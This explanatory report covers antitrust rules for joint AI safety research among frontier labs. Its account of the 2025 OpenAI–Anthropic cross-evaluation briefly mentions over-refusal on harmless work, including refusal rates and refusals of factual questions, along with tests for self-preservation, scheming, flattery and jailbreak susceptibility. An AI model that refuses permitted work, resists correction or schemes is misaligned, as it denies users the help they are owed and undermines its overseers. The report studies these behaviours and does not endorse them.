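A protocol needs different rules for walking out of a conversation that has strayed from permitted topics and for leaving the project. A researcher who walks out should tell everyone present why, because her objection protects the lab only if the others understood it. A lab that leaves the project for business reasons will want to explain as little as possible, because its reasons may reveal its plans.

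### Walking out of a conversation

The Corporate Legal Operations Consortium (CLOC), an association for people who run companies' legal departments, describes the usual steps in its *Antitrust Guidelines* (2024). Members should object to a discussion that appears to break the rules, leave promptly if it continues, insist that the minutes record their departure, and immediately tell CLOC's lawyer. A lab researcher should call her own lab's lawyer first, because a lawyer for the joint project also represents other participants.

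When someone leaves a meeting over an antitrust concern, the others have to notice. The American Concrete Institute's *Antitrust Compliance Toolkit* recommends a "noisy exit", also called the "tipped glass". In its quiz, the right response to a member who keeps proposing to ban a company from a trade show is to stand up quickly, knock over a glass of water and leave. The Institute ranks a quiet exit lower. Venable's *Model Association Antitrust Compliance Policy* has a simpler method, which is to tell everyone why you are leaving. Stating the reason is better evidence, because a witness may remember the spilled water years later but not why it was spilled. On a video call, a silent exit looks like a bad connection, so a researcher should give her reason aloud and in the chat before she disconnects.

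Venable's model policy advises members to leave any meeting where people are discussing improper subjects, while CLOC lets them object first and stay if the talk stops. CLOC's order suits research better, because scientists will often be unsure whether a remark about a test was improper. If someone proposes a common release date, though, the researcher should object and leave at once. She could say:

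> I don't want this information, and my lab did not ask for it. We make our own release decisions. I am leaving now, and I want the minutes to record the time and the reason.

The same applies outside meetings. In another of the Institute's quiz questions, a competitor at a hotel bar mentions a price rise that his company will announce on Monday. The member should refuse the information, end the conversation and contact the company's lawyer on the next business day, even though the news will soon be public.

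### Why silence is dangerous

The American Clean Power Association's *Antitrust Compliance Guidelines* warn that merely attending an illegal discussion "may be enough to imply acquiescence". CLOC adds that people who silently acquiesce can face criminal charges, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Both are cautious readings of US law, because prosecutors still have to prove that a person joined the agreement, and presence alone doesn't prove it. But a jury can consider presence along with what the companies did next, so a lab is in a weak position if its researcher sat quietly through a discussion about delaying releases and the lab then delayed one.

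Staying silent is riskier in the EU. In *Aalborg Portland A/S v Commission* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the European Court of Justice held that a company is liable if it tacitly approves an unlawful initiative without publicly distancing itself or reporting it to the authorities. The Court upheld five of the six appellants' fines and reduced the sixth. In *HFB and others v Commission* (2002), the European Court of First Instance had applied similar reasoning to companies that attend anticompetitive meetings without taking an active part. The judges reasoned that silence encourages the others to continue and makes the infringement harder to discover.

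Leaving an arrangement later doesn't excuse a company for staying silent at the meeting. According to Out-Law, the retailer JJB Sports told a UK tribunal that it had attended a meeting about price fixing without joining the discussion, and had later withdrawn from the arrangement. The tribunal still found that it had broken the law.

### Withdrawal under US law

US law on withdrawal applies to a company that has already joined a conspiracy. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the trial judge told the jury that a manufacturer could withdraw only by notifying every other member or by disclosing the scheme to law enforcement. The Supreme Court found this too narrow. It required "affirmative acts inconsistent with the object of the conspiracy", communicated in a way reasonably calculated to reach the other members. The manufacturers wanted the jury to consider their return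 to vigorous price competition as evidence of withdrawal. In a later decision, available on Justia, an appeals court read *Gypsum* as allowing a company to show withdrawal "in a variety of ways".

A member doesn't withdraw from an unlawful agreement simply by ceasing to take part, for example by missing the next three meetings. A US Department of Justice brief quotes the rule that a member must either make "a clean breast" to the authorities or communicate its departure to the others. If a lab had agreed to delay a model, announcing and releasing it on its own schedule could be an affirmative act of withdrawal, and the others would certainly hear of it.

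A defendant who claims to have withdrawn from a conspiracy has to prove it. Calvin Smith spent the last six years of a drug conspiracy in prison, and argued that he had left it more than five years before his indictment, too long ago for prosecutors to charge him. A jury convicted him, and in *Smith v. United States* (2013, FindLaw) a unanimous Supreme Court held that he had to show he had probably withdrawn, and that "passive nonparticipation" was not enough. Justice Scalia reasoned that a defendant knows what he did to leave, while the government would find it nearly impossible to prove that he did nothing. The case did not involve the Sherman Act, but Venable (2013) applied the ruling to criminal antitrust conspiracies.

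Withdrawal limits a company's responsibility for what the others do later and starts the time limit for a case against it, usually five years for criminal charges and four for private damages claims. It doesn't erase the original offense, since under Section 1 the agreement itself is the crime. The withdrawal date can matter a great deal financially, because a plaintiff can collect the whole group's trebled damages from one conspirator, and US antitrust law gives that company no right to recover a share from the rest.

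### Public distancing in the EU

A company may need to distance itself from even a single meeting. On June 13, 2001, the five companies that ran the Dutch mobile networks met and discussed cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up subscribers. The Dutch competition authority fined them. The companies argued that nobody would sensibly base its conduct on a single meeting, especially one with a legitimate purpose. The European Court of Justice answered in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) that the number of meetings competitors need in order to coordinate depends on the subject and the market, and that one may be enough for a one-time change.

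The Court also held that an exchange has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a planned change. Sharing a release date closely fits that description. The presumption that a company uses what it learns from its rivals applies even if they coordinated only once.

*Eturas* (2016), whose judgment appears in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, dealt with competitors that never met. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system. In August 2009 its administrator announced through the system's internal mail that it would cap online discounts at 3% from that afternoon. Agencies could still offer more, but only by taking extra technical steps. The competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful practice, although some said they had never read the message.

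The Court ruled that the authority could not infer that an agency knew of the message merely because it had been sent. Agencies that did know could be presumed to have joined in, unless they distanced themselves, reported the practice or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as regular discounts above the cap. An agency could object to the administrator alone because it could not know who else had received the message. Labs in a joint project know who the other participants are, so they should address an objection to all of them. Willkie's *The court rules on the burden of proof* (2016) reads the judgment as requiring a company to distance itself as quickly as possible or report without delay.

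Distancing works only if the other participants perceive it as distancing, according to the rule Heinemann and Gebicka quote. Bird & Bird explain that a company that receives unwanted information should tell whoever disclosed it that it does not want it. A private note to a lab's own lawyer is evidence of what the researcher thought, but it does not establish distancing because the rivals never saw it.

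| | US conspiracy law | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| A lab attends in silence | Prosecutors or plaintiffs must prove that it joined | If the meeting was anticompetitive, the lab is presumed to have joined |
| How it gets out | An act against the plan that is likely to reach the others, or disclosure to the authorities | A clear objection that the others understand, or a report to the authorities |
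| What it must prove | That it probably withdrew | That it distanced itself or reported; in cases without a meeting, other evidence may do |
| What it gains | Less liability for later acts and an earlier time limit | A prompt objection rebuts the presumption; a late one can only end its participation |

A lab that operates in both places can follow one procedure: object immediately, tell everyone involved, leave, and then decide its releases alone. *Eturas* also matters for labs whose AI agents read project channels. If an agent opens a message about a joint delay and no employee sees it, a court would have to decide whether the lab knew about it. Labs can avoid that question by having agents forward such messages to counsel at once.

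### Reporting a violation

A lab that finds itself in a cartel may want to report it as well as leave. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first company to report promptly and cooperate can avoid prosecution. If it also helps the victims, a separate statute limits the damages it owes in private suits to the actual harm from its own sales. The EU gives immunity from fines to the first company that qualifies, and Daimler received it in the car emissions case. Lithuania gave immunity to the agency that reported the discount cap.

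A noisy exit can hurt a lab's chance of leniency. It warns the other labs that someone may report them, and one of them may reach the authorities first. The European Commission also expects a company to keep a planned leniency application secret. The researcher should still object during the meeting, since she cannot later undo her silence. But counsel should take a day or two to decide whether to report before sending a written objection to every participant. Authorities can often hold a company's place in line while it investigates.

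Leniency rarely suits research mishaps, because a US applicant has to admit a criminal antitrust violation, and a scientist who accidentally reveals a training recipe has probably not committed one. Counsel can instead object in writing, without repeating the secret, and keep the people who heard it out of related commercial decisions.

### Leaving the project

A lab may also leave because the research has stopped being useful, or because it needs the staff elsewhere. An exit clause might read:

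> A participant may leave at any time by written notice to counsel for the others, and need not give a reason. Departure takes effect 30 days after notice, or immediately if the participant leaves on legal grounds. Within 30 days of departure, the departing participant will return or delete the others' confidential material, except copies that the law requires it to keep, which its outside counsel will hold. It will protect that material for as long as the remaining participants must. It may keep using joint results completed before it left, and the others may keep using what it contributed. It may report suspected violations of law to any authority. It remains free to do its own research and make its own release decisions.

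A lab should lose little by leaving. If it lost its rights in two years of joint work, its managers would have a reason to stay after hearing something improper. Confidentiality obligations expire on the same date for every lab, so a lab cannot end its obligations sooner by joining, collecting secrets and leaving early.

Deleting files does not remove what a model has learned from them, which is another reason to keep project material out of training data. The remaining labs should also replace any secret test questions that the departing lab has seen. Otherwise, even if that lab did nothing wrong, they would wonder whether its next high score came from having seen the questions.

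Joint inventions need their own terms. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent can normally use the invention without the others' consent, but all of them normally have to join a suit to enforce it. A lab that has left could block an infringement suit by refusing to join, unless the labs agree in advance who may sue. The EU's 2023 exemption for joint research requires that all parties have full access to the final results. Before the labs sign, counsel should settle how that applies to a lab that leaves halfway.

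### What a researcher cannot return

A scientist who returns a document may still remember the ideas in it. Technology companies sometimes address this with a "residuals clause", which lets staff use whatever they remember without having deliberately memorized it. The clause prevents lawsuits over ordinary learning, but it also lets a lab keep most of what is shared by sending researchers with excellent memories. Without one, a lab that leaves could be accused every time it publishes something similar. For AI labs, a compromise clause would cover general methods and the shared tests, but exclude training recipes and anything about unreleased models.

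In a residuals clause, the labs let each other use what their staff remember from the project, but the clause doesn't protect them from antitrust law. If a lab leaves in March knowing that a rival will launch in June, it still knows the date in April, so its limits on who may hear or act on the date must continue after it leaves.

A record of what a lab knew before joining can settle some disputes after it leaves. Before joining, each lab writes a dated description of its related research and leaves it, sealed, with its outside lawyers. Suppose Lab C hears about Lab A's new safeguard in June and releases a similar one in October. If Lab C's sealed file from May describes its first experiments with the same method, Lab A has much less reason to suspect copying. Lab C could give the others a cryptographic fingerprint of the file without showing them the contents. This is a short code that would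 no longer match if anyone changed the file.

The record does not cover ideas that Lab C has independently after it joins. Regular updates help, but researchers dislike writing them, and lawyers may be tempted to describe the work so broadly that the record seems to cover everything. Neither updates nor broad descriptions help when a remark in a meeting turns a half-formed idea into a working method. Nobody, including the researcher, may be able to say where that idea came from.

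### Warnings after departure

A lab that leaves may stop receiving safety warnings. If the remaining labs later discover a jailbreak that also works on the departed lab's models, that lab's users are exposed because of a decision they had no part in. The prospect of losing warnings also gives a lab a reason to stay in an improper discussion.

The labs could send urgent warnings through a neutral body outside the project, which would pass them to any developer whose released models may be affected, whether or not that developer belongs to the project. A warning would describe the flaw and how to test for it, but not who found it. Former participants would have to send warnings as well as receive them, so that no lab could benefit from the others' warnings without contributing its own. Like the trustee that pools the labs' data, the neutral body should not recommend a common response, such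 as withdrawing a product.

This works best for flaws in models that the public can already use. If the danger appears only in an unreleased model, even an anonymous warning may reveal that model, because only a few companies could have built it. The body also needs staff who can tell a serious flaw from a minor one within hours, and the people best able to do that often work for the labs.

### What a departure reveals

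Leaving a project can give competitors information they would not otherwise have. If Lab B leaves a project on cyberattacks, the other members may guess, rightly or wrongly, that its next model is unusually good at hacking, or that it wants to release sooner than the group's tests would comfortably allow. If the project relies on the NCRPA's damages limit, it must also report the change in membership to the government, and the notice will make Lab B's departure public.

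A lab's departure reveals less to its rivals if the project ends for everyone each year and each lab decides privately whether to sign again, because the timing of the departure doesn't stand out. The remaining labs should not discuss why it left or agree to treat it differently, since speculating about its plans is still discussing a rival's future conduct. A lab that leaves over an unlawful discussion can't wait for the renewal date and leave quietly, because it has to object promptly and unmistakably.

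A lab can often pause one workstream instead of leaving the whole project. If biology tests and jailbreak tests have separate rosters, agendas and workspaces, counsel can stop the biology work after an improper disclosure and let the rest continue. The pause needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, by which every lab's counsel either approves a restart or closes the workstream. It should apply only to the joint research, because a pause in training or releasing models would itself be a restraint on competition.

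Separate workstreams do little good when the same four researchers attend all of them, as may happen at a small lab. If they heard a proposal in the biology meeting to delay releases and attended the jailbreak meeting the next morning, the other participants could reasonably think nobody had objected.

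## Agency review and officials in the room

A lab that fully follows its protocol may still have to persuade a court that the protocol was good enough. In the United States, labs can get outside scrutiny earlier, either by asking an antitrust agency to review a project before it starts or by working under one of the few statutes that protect competitors who meet under official supervision. An agency letter is easier to get but gives much less protection than these statutes do.

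### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies request a business review letter by writing to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Department's regulation limits the procedure to proposed conduct, so labs should apply before they exchange anything. Labs that have already started talking can ask only about what they plan to do next.

Applicants must make "full and true disclosure", including background information, copies of every operative document and an account of any oral understandings. For the invented project on cyberattack tests, that means the protocol, any contract between the labs, a description of the shared tests and the facts about each lab's business. Counsel should also disclose any informal agreement among the researchers to warn each other before publishing results, because a letter based on an incomplete account is of little use. The Division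 can ask for more documents, investigate on its own or refuse the request. Its staff cannot give clearance orally.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division states whether it currently intends to challenge the project, or declines to take a position. The letter covers only the companies that made the request, so a lab that joins the project later cannot rely on it. The Division can change its mind, but according to its regulation, it has never brought a criminal case after saying it did not intend to sue, provided that the companies had disclosed everything. That record may be the most valuable part of the procedure for researchers who worry about prosecution.

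The regulation sets no deadline for answering requests. In 1992 the Department said it would try to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving the information it needed, but some answers take longer. Avanci, which licenses wireless patents to carmakers, asked about a new licensing program in November 2019 and received its answer in July 2020.

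### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC offers a similar service. The commissioners answer requests that raise new questions or matters of significant public interest, and the agency's staff can answer others. If a lab presents all the facts and relies in good faith on the commissioners' opinion, the FTC promises not to proceed against it for what it did before they withdrew the opinion. Staff opinions don't include this promise.

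The FTC normally won't give an opinion that would require extensive investigation or testing, so labs should ask about their information-sharing rules rather than a model's technical risks. For example, the agency is unlikely to judge whether a hacking score of 60% makes a model dangerous, but it can judge whether a rule about who sees the score protects competition.

Neither kind of answer binds private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or foreign authorities, so labs that obtain a letter should also file under the NCRPA.

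### The medical suppliers' letters of 2020

The agencies worked much faster during the pandemic. On March 24, 2020, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4, the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein, to work together on finding and delivering protective equipment and medicines. In July, it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information that could speed up the manufacture of antibody treatments.

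The Department relied on several safeguards:

- The distributors worked with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department, which coordinated the national effort.
- They promised not to use the cooperation to raise prices, reduce output or quality, or profiteer from the pandemic.
- The drug companies limited their exchange to manufacturing matters, such as capacity and raw materials, and left out the prices of their treatments.
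- Both groups tied the cooperation to the pandemic, so that it would not become a permanent arrangement.

Labs could copy most of this. A project on jailbreaks could exclude prices, end on a fixed date and share only what researchers need to fix safeguards. But the 2020 companies were cooperating to produce more, and they promised not to reduce output. Labs that agreed to delay their models could not make that promise, so the letters support joint testing far better than a joint pause.

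### Why an official's presence isn't enough

A government official's attendance does not by itself make a meeting safe, though companies sometimes assume it does. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Major oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the 1930s to stop it from pushing prices down, and they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court said that even if officials had "winked at" the buying programs, the companies had no immunity because they had not obtained it in the way Congress specified.

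The same would apply to a lab that told a White House adviser about a joint delay and received an encouraging reply. An official's participation protects the labs only if a statute provides that protection and the labs follow its procedure.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may directly threaten national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about AI-assisted attacks on power grids would fit more easily than one about AI risk in general.

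The procedure has these steps:

1. An official whom the Senate has confirmed, acting with the president's delegated power, consults the Attorney General and the FTC chair at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
2. The official publishes the time, place and nature of each drafting meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days in advance.
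3. The official chairs the meeting, and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend. Members of the public may attend too, unless the subject allows a closed session, as classified information or trade secrets would.
4. The chair sends both antitrust agencies a full verbatim transcript.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.
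6. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Once the work begins, the companies have to keep minutes and other records and open them to the sponsor and the antitrust agencies. In return, they get a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under state law, for actions within the agreement's scope. A company relying on the defense has to prove that it followed the rules, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

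Of the existing routes described here, only this one might protect an agreement to delay models, and only if the government itself sponsored the delay. An official would have to be willing to propose the delay, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the administration's stance on AI regulation as hands-off.

The government has seldom used Section 708 in recent decades. At the start of 2020, the only active agreements concerned tankers and cargo ships for military emergencies. FEMA added one for medical supplies that year, and in 2025 the Energy Department began organizing one for nuclear fuel. Despite the urgency of the pandemic, FEMA's agreement took effect on August 17, 2020, nearly three months after the May 21 public meeting on the draft.

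### The oil companies' agreement

The closest thing to a permanent supervised arrangement is in the oil industry. After the 1973 embargo, oil-importing countries created the International Energy Program, which included plans to share supplies in an emergency. Governments needed oil companies' help, and the companies could not plan who would ship what without exchanging sensitive information. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave the companies an antitrust defense if they worked under approved agreements.

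The statute requires advance notice with an agenda, and it gives the Attorney General and the FTC a part in both drafting the agreements and carrying them out. It also requires a full record of meetings, with a verbatim transcript where practicable. The requirement most relevant to labs is that participants must also keep a full record of their communications outside meetings. For software researchers, that would include chat messages and comments on code, most of which their systems already log automatically.

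The Energy Department has continued to publish notices and agendas for the industry's advisory meetings. In emergencies, governments have mainly released oil from their own stocks, so companies have rarely needed the antitrust defense for the large-scale sharing Congress had in mind.

| | Agency letter or opinion | Section 708 agreement | International energy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The Justice Department or the FTC | The sponsoring official and the Attorney General | The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC |
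| Officials at meetings | None | An official chairs drafting meetings, and both antitrust agencies attend | Antitrust officials may take part throughout |
| Record | Whatever the companies choose to keep | Transcripts of drafting meetings and records of later work | Full record of meetings and other communications |
| Effect on private lawsuits | Persuasive at most | A defense if the companies followed the rules | A defense if the companies followed the rules |

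### What officials told the labs in September 2026

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Amodei's September 12 essay, which said that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled discussions between labs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that a footnote in the essay mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Mediation could take place under Section 708, but a general waiver would need a new law.

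FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he objected to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation would create "barriers to entry" for new rivals. Mondaq quotes a shorter version of the remark as "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He mainly objected to protecting the leading firms from competition, and did not say that joint safety tests are unlawful.

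Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, then head of the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. On September 17 he said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, and that nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, which carries Bloomberg's report. He also said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement on sharing cyber threat information to cover AI. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, apparently without consulting his office.

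Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October 7 AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Justice Department's December guidance on AI, as Smalley describes it, explains how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. Her account does not mention cooperation between rivals.

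### Former officials and other experts

Former enforcers who disagree with the administration on much else reached a similar conclusion. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said existing law could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who previously led the Antitrust Division, said real collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq reports both statements. They are reassuring for labs that want to compare tests, but Kanter also said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, which offers little support for a pause.

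In November, most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panelists also preferred guidance to an exemption. One panelist thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under current law. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance, because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without one or the other.

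Panelists who preferred guidance argued that agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility is a drawback for labs, which lost the 2000 guidelines when the agencies withdrew them. Guidance also can't create an exemption. Mondaq illustrates this with the FTC's January 2025 statement on workers who organize, which only interpreted an exemption Congress had already enacted.

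Others have proposed ways to proceed without a new law. Lawfare published a proposal for the agencies to restore guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, alongside safe harbors from Congress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued in September that labs had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested, since existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are more hostile to the companies. They call the exemption request "a ruse" but still support safety talks under rules, and they offer a way to structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

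### Delay

If labs ask about testing three named models, they may replace all three during an eight-month review. They should instead describe lasting categories, such as "publicly released models" and "scores on shared tests", so that a new model doesn't require a new request. They would still need a new request to share a new kind of information, such as training methods.

Emergency warnings can't wait for review, but labs can submit their emergency procedure to the Division in advance. The submission would cover who may send a warning and what it may contain.

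Review makes most sense for a project that will last several years or that shares something unusual, such as facts about unreleased models. For a six-month comparison of public models under a narrow scope statement, the review letter could take longer than the research. For that kind of project, an NCRPA notification and a good protocol are probably enough.

### Disclosure

The Justice Department publishes a business review request along with its answer. It also makes the supporting information public within 30 days, unless the companies show good cause to withhold it, such as trade secrets in the material. Even if the companies withdraw the request, the Department may keep the documents and use them for other government purposes, which could include an investigation.

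The labs can keep dangerous findings out of the file. An antitrust lawyer judging whether a project restricts competition needs to know that the labs will share methods for getting past a safeguard, but not the methods themselves. Section 708's public notices make it harder to keep findings secret. A notice that three labs will meet next Tuesday about AI-designed pathogens could reveal to the public, including possible attackers, that one of them has found something.

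Officials can close a sensitive meeting, but this shuts out competitors with a legitimate interest in what the largest labs agree on. Smaller companies already complain about this in other AI policy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that a June 2026 order allows the government to classify the tests that decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on the framework. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A reasonable compromise is to publish the protocol, the participants and the general subjects, and to close only the sessions on specific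 findings.

Amodei also proposed putting outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, inside each lab. Holland & Knight points out that this requires no coordination between competitors. It also lets someone check a lab's conduct without a joint meeting. An evaluator who works at two labs could carry a release date from one to the other, so evaluators would need their own limits. Their independence is also disputed. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall.

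### Political pressure

Antitrust officials work for an administration with its own AI policy. Ferguson said at Georgetown that the president would set AI policy for the federal government. A Supreme Court decision has made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Woodward has defended political appointees' role in enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

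Changes in the Division's leadership matter because a letter records only what the Division intends on the day it signs. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Division's head stepped down in February 2026 and that the president nominated Adam Candeub for the post on July 21. Omeed Assefi served as acting head after the departure, and Stanley Woodward had taken over by mid-June, according to PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division*. Assefi had said in April that his team wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*). A new head could weigh those goals differently and is free to revisit an old letter.

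Supervision gives officials more direct influence. Under Section 708 the sponsor chairs the drafting meetings and can refuse to certify the agreement. It could use these powers to press the labs to share their hacking results with the military, or to drop a test that would embarrass the administration. A lab that refuses may lose its antitrust defense for future work, and may also worry about losing a government contract it hopes to win. The statute does not prevent a lab from leaving a voluntary agreement, but leaving would carry the same risks.

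The protocol should apply to officials too. They should submit agenda items in advance, and the minutes should record any request they make that goes beyond the scope statement. If an official suggests in an ordinary meeting that every lab hold back its next model until spring, a researcher should object as she would if a rival lab had suggested it, and the minutes should name the official.

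## A joint safety project taken through the protocol

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies published their results, but outsiders know almost nothing about how lawyers supervised the research. This section uses an invented project because no public record shows an agenda item going through every part of a protocol.

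### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

Anthropic ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of its own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). In the largest test, an AI agent played the user in thousands of simulated conversations to see whether the models would help with crimes, flatter a deluded user or try to preserve themselves. In return, OpenAI (2025) tested whether Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, schemed, or kept to a developer's instructions when a user argued against them.

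Each lab used the other's API, the interface through which outside developers use a model, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The labs also shared their findings with each other before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

The two labs kept much more separate than they shared. They excluded unreleased models, so Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. Each lab chose its own tests and ran them with its own tools. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, the notes a model writes before it answers, so it had to leave out every test that depended on it. Neither account of the method mentions any exchange of training methods, budgets or release plans.

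Both companies published their results on August 27. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions but less resistant to jailbreaks. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts. Customers care about these safety results too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* treated them as guidance for businesses choosing how to evaluate GPT-5.

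The exchange before publication is the most delicate step for antitrust purposes. If two labs agreed to drop each other's embarrassing findings, buyers would lose a comparison that might have changed what they bought. A protocol can let the tested lab correct factual errors while the testing lab keeps sole control over what it publishes. Each 2025 report criticized the other company's models and disclosed weaknesses in the publisher's own, which is some evidence that the labs did not agree to withhold criticism.

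Neither company mentions antitrust counsel, agenda review, a list of approved participants, minutes or an exit rule in its account of the method, though they may have had all of these. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the labs kept to public models, but neither company gives that reason. No lab appears to have published its protocol for joint research, and Felstead notes in his longer paper that very few details are public about how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information.

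The two companies were also in a dispute over access that summer. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on August 1 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic considered this a breach of its terms of service, while OpenAI said the access served industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The same API query can check whether a rival's model is safe or help a lab build a better model of its own. A joint project should therefore have its own accounts, so that each lab can tell project tests from ordinary competition.

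In 2026 the companies discussed more formal terms, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on the talks in September. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) said the agreement would have been legally binding, given each company API access to the other's commercial models and barred both from keeping the other's data. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, added that the companies and their lawyers had discussed the terms earlier in the year, and that the deal excluded unreleased models. Rai wrote that nobody had presented the deal as complete.

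These terms are suitably narrow, but the ban on keeping data means that a lab that deletes everything cannot later show what its tests involved. The labs could keep a log of which tests they ran, on which model and when, and delete the answers.

### Four items for one meeting

Suppose Labs A, B and C have adopted the sample scope clause, which lets them compare hacking tests of released models but excludes training methods, release dates and unreleased models. Researchers propose four items for the next monthly meeting:

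- Lab A has found a jailbreak that works on all three labs' released models.
- Lab B has a way of testing that draws much better hacking performance out of the same model.
- Lab A has a training method that makes models follow human intent more closely, and customers prefer the models it produces.
- Lab C's newest released model did alarmingly well on the hacking tests, and some researchers want every lab to delay its next release.

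Counsel for the three labs might treat them like this:

| | Jailbreak | Test method | Training method | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' proposal | "Jailbreak that beats all our models: how and when do we fix it?" | "Lab B's trick for higher hacking scores" | "Lab A's new training method: should we all use it?" | "Lab C's result: should we all wait?" |
| Counsel's version | "Safeguard failure on released models: description, and whether each lab can reproduce it" | "Shared test procedure, version 3: tools, number of attempts, scores of released models" | "Do released models keep to a ban on hacking help when a user argues?" | None |
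| Who attends | Test designers, safeguard engineers, counsel | Test designers and counsel; clean teams only for a restricted appendix | Test designers, researchers who train models, counsel | Nobody |
| Minutes | Document number, which labs reproduced the failure, date for publication | Test version, scores, existence of the appendix | Test version, scores, any question that counsel stopped | If someone raises it anyway: the objection, the time and who left |
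| What stops the discussion | A proposal for a common fix, or any remark about the next model | A question about a commercial product or an unreleased model | A question about the recipe, or a promise to adopt it | Any attempt to begin it |
| Outcome | Passes | Survives without the extra training step | Survives as a test; the recipe stays out | No wording works |

### The jailbreak

The scope clause covers the jailbreak because a safeguard failed during the shared tests. The Frontier Model Forum also lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities its members share. Lab A can describe the attack, and the other labs can try it on their own released models and report whether it worked.

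Counsel objects to the second half of the researchers' proposal. Customers notice how strict a safeguard is, because a strict filter stops more attacks but also refuses more innocent requests. Bowman and colleagues measured this in 2025, using extreme scenarios. OpenAI's o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and models over-refused most often on harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity. A company that employs security staff might choose its model based on that difference. If the three labs agreed on one filter, they would stop competing over how to block attacks without annoying customers, much as the carmakers stopped competing over how well to clean exhaust.

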